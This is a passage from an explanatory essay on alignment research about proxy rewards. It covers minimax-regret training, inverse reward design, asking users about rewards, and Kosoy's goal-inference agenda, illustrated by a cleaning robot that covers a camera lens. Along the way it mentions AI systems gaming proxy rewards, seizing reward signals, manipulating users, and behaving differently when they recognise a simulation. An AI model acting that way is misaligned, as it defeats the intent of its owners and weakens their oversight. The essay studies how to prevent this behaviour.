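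Ordinary training tries to maximise the average reward over the training levels, but in practice it stops slightly short of the maximum, say by ε. Suppose the total reward in any level lies between 0 and 1. According to their first theorem, if α is no greater than ε, some policy within ε of the training maximum pursues the proxy perfectly after training and falls more than βC short of the best intended reward. The proof uses a policy that always pursues the proxy. This policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α.

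A cleaning robot trains in bare rooms 99% of the time and in living rooms 1% of the time, but later works in living rooms 90% of the time. It earns a reward of 1 for a clean floor and 0 for a dirty one.

| Policy | Bare room | Living room | Average in training | Average in use | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeps everywhere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hangs the cloth whenever it can | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1 |

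If training stops within 0.01 of the maximum, it could produce either robot. The theorem does not predict which, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave inductive bias out of their model.

The last column gives the policy's largest regret in any level, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible reward. In minimax-regret training, a second program, the adversary, chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to minimize that highest regret. The adversary would keep sending the robot with the cloth to living rooms until the robot learned to sweep.

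Their second theorem shows that any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible also comes within ε of the best intended reward on any mix of levels. An agent that can tell which level it is in could in principle act perfectly in all of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0, and such a policy has a regret of at most ε on every level. The learner's bias still determines which of these policies it learns, but none of them falls more than ε short of the best intended reward.

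The adversary must look for high regret, not just low reward. If one of the rooms were flooded and no robot could clean it, an adversary looking for low reward would send the robot there every time, and the robot would learn nothing. The robot's regret in the flooded room is 0 because no robot could do better there, so an adversary looking for high regret would send it to other rooms.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three maze games. In one, the cheese was usually in a corner; in another, it was usually on a dish; the third was a version of the game with keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents generalised as intended only when that share reached about 10% in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. Training for much longer helped only slightly in the dish game.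 These shares are much larger than the calculation in which 43 labels closed a 180-bit gap would suggest. That calculation assumes a learner that makes full use of every label, whereas an agent in training can ignore a rare kind of level with little effect on its average reward.

The adversaries did better. One stored high-regret levels and replayed them. A more advanced one, ACCEL, also made small random edits to the levels it replayed. In the corner game, both worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. When ACCEL could calculate each level's best possible score exactly, it was highly robust in all three games, even with one distinguishing level in 100,000.

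Outside simple mazes, the best possible score is usually unknown. A common estimate is the highest score the agent has ever achieved in the level. But if the robot has never swept a living room, its highest score and estimated regret there are both 0, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing that room again. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think a similar problem affected the game with keys and chests, where agents seldom earned a high score by chance in the distinguishing levels. ACCEL did worse in that game than ordinary training when it used estimated scores. The adversaries also had to find distinguishing levels. If the training mix contained none, ACCEL succeeded only when its edits could create them.

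For the method to work, the training reward has to be correct in the distinguishing levels, which matters for Kosoy's argument. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers may get the reward wrong in those levels. Suppose the owner measures regret with the camera's reward. A robot that sweeps the living room then has a regret of 590 points, so the adversary would keep sending it to living rooms until it learned to hang the cloth. The method would then have removed the misgeneralisation that had been protecting the owner.

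Once the adversary has found distinguishing situations, designers also have to be able to train in them. A simulator or a learned model of the world can provide many that would be too dangerous to stage, although a capable system may recognise a simulation and behave differently in it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable systems to be better adversaries too. If none of the available situations is distinguishing, they suggest other approaches, such as an agent that recognises unfamiliar situations and asks an expert what to do.

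### Treating the reward as evidence

When designers cannot supply a correct reward for new situations, the system can at least remain uncertain about what the reward should be. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes that a robot treat its reward function as evidence about what the designer wants in the environment she had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. She thinks only of maps with dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava.

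The method assumes that Alice is more likely to choose a proxy if it leads to behaviour she likes in the training environment:

P(proxy | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × average intended reward of the behaviour the proxy produces in training)

Here β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to combine this formula with a prior over possible intended rewards and get a probability for each.

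Suppose the intended reward is 10 for reaching the target and -1 for each square of dirt the robot crosses. On the training map, the robot can cross four squares of dirt and two of grass, or go around the grass on eight squares of dirt. Alice has two proxies, one for each route, and picks the one that sends the robot around the grass.

If each square of grass really lowers her reward by 3, going around is worth 2 to her and going across is worth 0. With β = 1, she would pick the proxy that sends the robot around with probability 88%. If grass lowers her reward no more than dirt does, going across is worth 4, and the probability falls to 12%. Her choice is therefore about 7.4 times as likely in the first case, which is evidence that she dislikes the robot walking on grass.

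The robot can't learn anything about lava from her choice, because every possible value of lava leads to the same behaviour on a map that has none. Suppose the robot starts out considering −20, −1 and +18 equally likely values for a square of lava. They remain equally likely after it sees the proxy. On a new map, the direct route crosses four squares of dirt and two of lava, and the detour crosses ten squares of dirt.

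| Value of a square of lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −34 | 0 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 |
| +18 | 42 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 0 |
| Worst case | −34 | 0 |

If Alice's proxy treats lava like dirt, a robot that takes it literally walks through the lava. A robot that maximises the average reward does the same, because averaging over the three rewards is equivalent to giving lava its average value, −1. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't protect the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add risk-averse planning, in which the robot samples rewards from its posterior distribution and chooses the plan with the best worst case. The robot then takes the detour.

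The cleaning robot could use the same rule. Suppose it considers both a clean picture and a clean floor as possible goals. Sweeping the living room earns 3,000 points under either reward, but hanging the cloth earns nothing if the owner wanted a clean floor. The worst case for sweeping is much better than for hanging the cloth, so the robot sweeps without knowing which reward the owner meant.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried this on randomly generated maps, with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test. Robots that treated the reward as evidence entered the lava less often than robots that took it literally. In another experiment, the robot had two sensors whose readings agreed on all the terrain in training, but on lava, one gave readings like those for the target and the other gave readings like those for grass. A robot that took the reward literally could go to the lava, while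 one that treated it as evidence went to a target that both sensors identified.

"Inverse Reward Design" also describes a harder version of the experiment, in which neither Alice nor the robot had a lava detector. The robot received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. When Alice fitted her reward directly to these numbers, using examples of dirt, grass and targets, the robot still avoided lava. When she instead trained a classifier to sort squares into those three types and based the reward on its output, every method did much worse, because the classifier could easily label lava as a target.

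Planning for the worst case makes the robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. If lava were worth +18, the robot in the table would still take the detour and miss 42 points. The plan also depends on the zero point for rewards. If standing still counts as zero under every reward, a very uncertain robot will tend to stay where it is. In preliminary tests, the best zero point was what the robot would typically have encountered in training, probably because the test maps were similar to the training maps.

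The most serious limitation for Kosoy's argument is that the method needs a suitable prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it cannot be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Their rewards were weighted sums of features, in which a penalty for lava is as easy to express as a bonus. A strong simplicity bias would be less helpful. In the earlier example, the patched rule, which also forbids covering the lens, was 15 bits longer than the clean-picture rule, so this bias would make it 32,768 times less likely. If these were the main candidates, a sample of 1,000 rewards would include the patched rule only about 3% of the time. Otherwise, the robot would have no reason to avoid using the cloth.

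### Asking about second-best behaviour

A robot that is uncertain about its reward can also ask questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys plane tickets for Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid a night flight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the right ticket from the training list, a $7 non-stop flight by day. The program never picked a night flight by mistake during training, so she forgot to penalise night flights, and it later buys a cheap one that she doesn't want.

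Treating her reward as evidence does not solve this problem, because the reward shows only that the $7 flight was the best on the list, which would be true whether or not she minded flying at night. Mindermann and colleagues' program therefore has her choose between two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. One would lead it to buy a $6 night flight, and the other an $8 day flight. Neither is the ticket she wants, but she prefers the second, so the program learns that she will pay extra to avoid flying at night.

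The program chooses the question with the highest expected information gain, which is its uncertainty about Alice's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it already knew her true reward. The subtraction rules out questions that are hard to predict only because Alice herself would be unsure. A series of small questions can also reveal more than one large choice. Alice can give only five possible answers when she picks the best of five rewards, but comparing them in pairs can reveal any of 120 orderings.

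Mindermann and colleagues simulated buying tickets and navigating a grid with hot and cold objects, then tested the inferred rewards in new environments. After as few as five answers, even randomly chosen small questions led to better choices than ordinary inverse reward design, and carefully chosen questions did better still. The questions could use simple rewards even when the true reward involved hundreds of interactions between features. However, the simulated users answered according to the same formula the program used to interpret their answers, and real users may make mistakes that the formula does not allow for.

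The method could find out how Alice felt about night flights only because the training list contained some, even though the program had never chosen one. Mindermann and colleagues make the same point about lava. For the cleaning robot, the method could learn more from the bare rooms, such as whether the owner minds a broken broom more than a few crumbs, but it could not learn what the owner thinks of a covered lens unless some training room had one. Mindermann and colleagues suggest designing training environments for this purpose, which again means finding distinguishing situations.

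Expert answers are usually expensive, while proxy feedback is often cheap. In *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, Zhu, De Souza and colleagues (2025) consider language models in fields such as medicine, education and law, where a little expert data is often available. They prove that if the proxy feedback meets certain conditions, adding it lets a model learn the intended policy from less expert data. They also describe how to adapt existing model architectures to achieve this.

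A proxy can reduce the number of answers needed from an expert. Suppose the cleaning robot's owner starts with 1,024 candidate rewards, and the camera's scores in the bare rooms eliminate all but four. If each of the expert's answers halves the number of candidates, two answers are enough, compared with ten without the camera. This works only if the intended reward is among the four. The camera's scores could have eliminated it if the camera once gave the robot a point for parking on a crumb. The expert must also judge situations in which the four remaining rewards differ.

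### Choosing the prior on purpose

Kosoy proposes building agents with an explicit prior. She told Byrnes that wireheading, self-modification and inner misalignment can all be seen as traps, mistakes that an agent cannot undo. *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023* (Kosoy, 2023) gives an example with two possible environments. In one, action A leads permanently to a reward of −1 and action B permanently to +1. In the other, the results are reversed. The agent cannot test which environment it is in without risking a permanent loss, so its success depends on its prior. If it gives the first environment a probability of 90%, action B has an expected reward of 0.8. Nobody has chosen that probability in a neural network, but designers who write down the prior can examine it and try to prove how the agent will behave.

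A simplicity prior alone would not solve the problem. AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, uses a Solomonoff prior over programs that predict its observations, and its goal depends only on those observations. An agent like this might well adopt the rule that reward is certain bits in its input. Kosoy regards both features as flaws. Physics is simple when stated in terms of particles or fields, but extremely complicated when stated in terms of the colours that reach someone's eye. People also care about things they never observe, such as how many people have malaria.

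Kosoy's main proposal is Physicalist Superimitation, which she has since renamed Computational Superimitation. The agent has a prior over hypotheses about the whole universe, none of which gives the agent a privileged position. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory Kosoy developed with others, is meant to determine which programs are running in the universe each hypothesis describes. The agent looks for the program that corresponds to its user, works out the user's goal, and pursues it more effectively than the user could. It does not learn its goal from a reward signal, so there is no signal for it to seize.

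Working out the goal raises the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann described, since a person's behaviour fits many absurd goals. Kosoy's answer is to score each candidate goal. If the person's prior beliefs are held fixed, the score is

K(simplest policy that does at least as well by the goal) − K(goal)

where K is description length. A goal scores well if it is short but hard to achieve as well as the person does. Suppose the cleaning robot's owner behaves in a way that takes 1,000 bits to describe. The other numbers in the table are invented too.

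| Candidate goal | Simplest policy that does as well | Description of the goal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner wants | 900 bits | 200 bits | 700 |
| To do exactly what the owner does | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 0 |
| Nothing | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0 |
| The opposite of what the owner wants | 10 bits | 205 bits | −195 |

The last goal scores badly because the owner achieves it no better than someone who did nothing would. The score therefore distinguishes a goal from its opposite, which a simplicity bias alone could not do. It relies on the assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they want, which is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann thought necessary.

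A reader pointed out a weakness in the score. Given the goal and unlimited computing time, a short, general planning program might do as well as the owner. If the program took 100 bits and the goal 200, the simplest policy would take about 300 bits instead of 900, and the score would fall from 700 to 100. Kosoy agreed that this was important and said a realistic version would have to count computing time as well as length. She had also conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour would determine its goal almost uniquely, but readers found counterexamples to her original statement. She thinks other versions might be true.

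An agent that has to infer a user's goal may also struggle to pursue it better than the user does. According to Kosoy, the agent could infer the goal exactly only if the user were a perfect agent, and then it could not improve on the user. Real users are imperfect, so the agent might lose more by misunderstanding the goal than it gained by pursuing it better. She hopes to give the agent an advantage through greater computing power, or through actions and observations that the user lacks.

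The agent must also identify the right person. Kosoy imagines the agent waking up in a room with its user, who can see everything it prints while it watches the user through a camera. It can identify the user because, early on, no other agent affects it or is affected by it as quickly and directly. It then infers the user's goal from the time before it began to influence the user, so it has no incentive to manipulate the user into wanting something easier. This would also avoid the rule about the owner's approval, because the agent would not be learning from approval.

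All of this assumes that people have goals that can be inferred, at least approximately. Critics often object that people are irrational or inconsistent. Kosoy replies that anyone who calls an AI "aligned" or "safe" already assumes people have more or less definite values, and that the theory can be extended if a single goal per person turns out to be too simple. The scores also depend on the choice of description language. If the agent makes a mistake about its user, the mistake may be difficult to correct. Kosoy warned that the agent in an earlier version, once confident about whom it served, would defer to people only as far as the inferred goal required.

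There is much less evidence for this approach than for the other two. Superimitation is an informal plan, with no experiments and no known algorithm that could carry it out. In an undated funding request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy calls it one candidate for a protocol that her theory might eventually prove safe. Her team had two people at the time.

Designers might also deliberately choose the bias of an ordinary neural network. Kosoy thinks current deep learning algorithms may already approximate the kind of efficient, general prior she is looking for, so a theory of their bias could help to identify it. *Learning Theory* is a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute for understanding what shapes a model's generalisation and turning those factors into "levers of control". Designers would still have to know which way to adjust the bias, and Teney and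 colleagues needed distinguishing examples to find that out.
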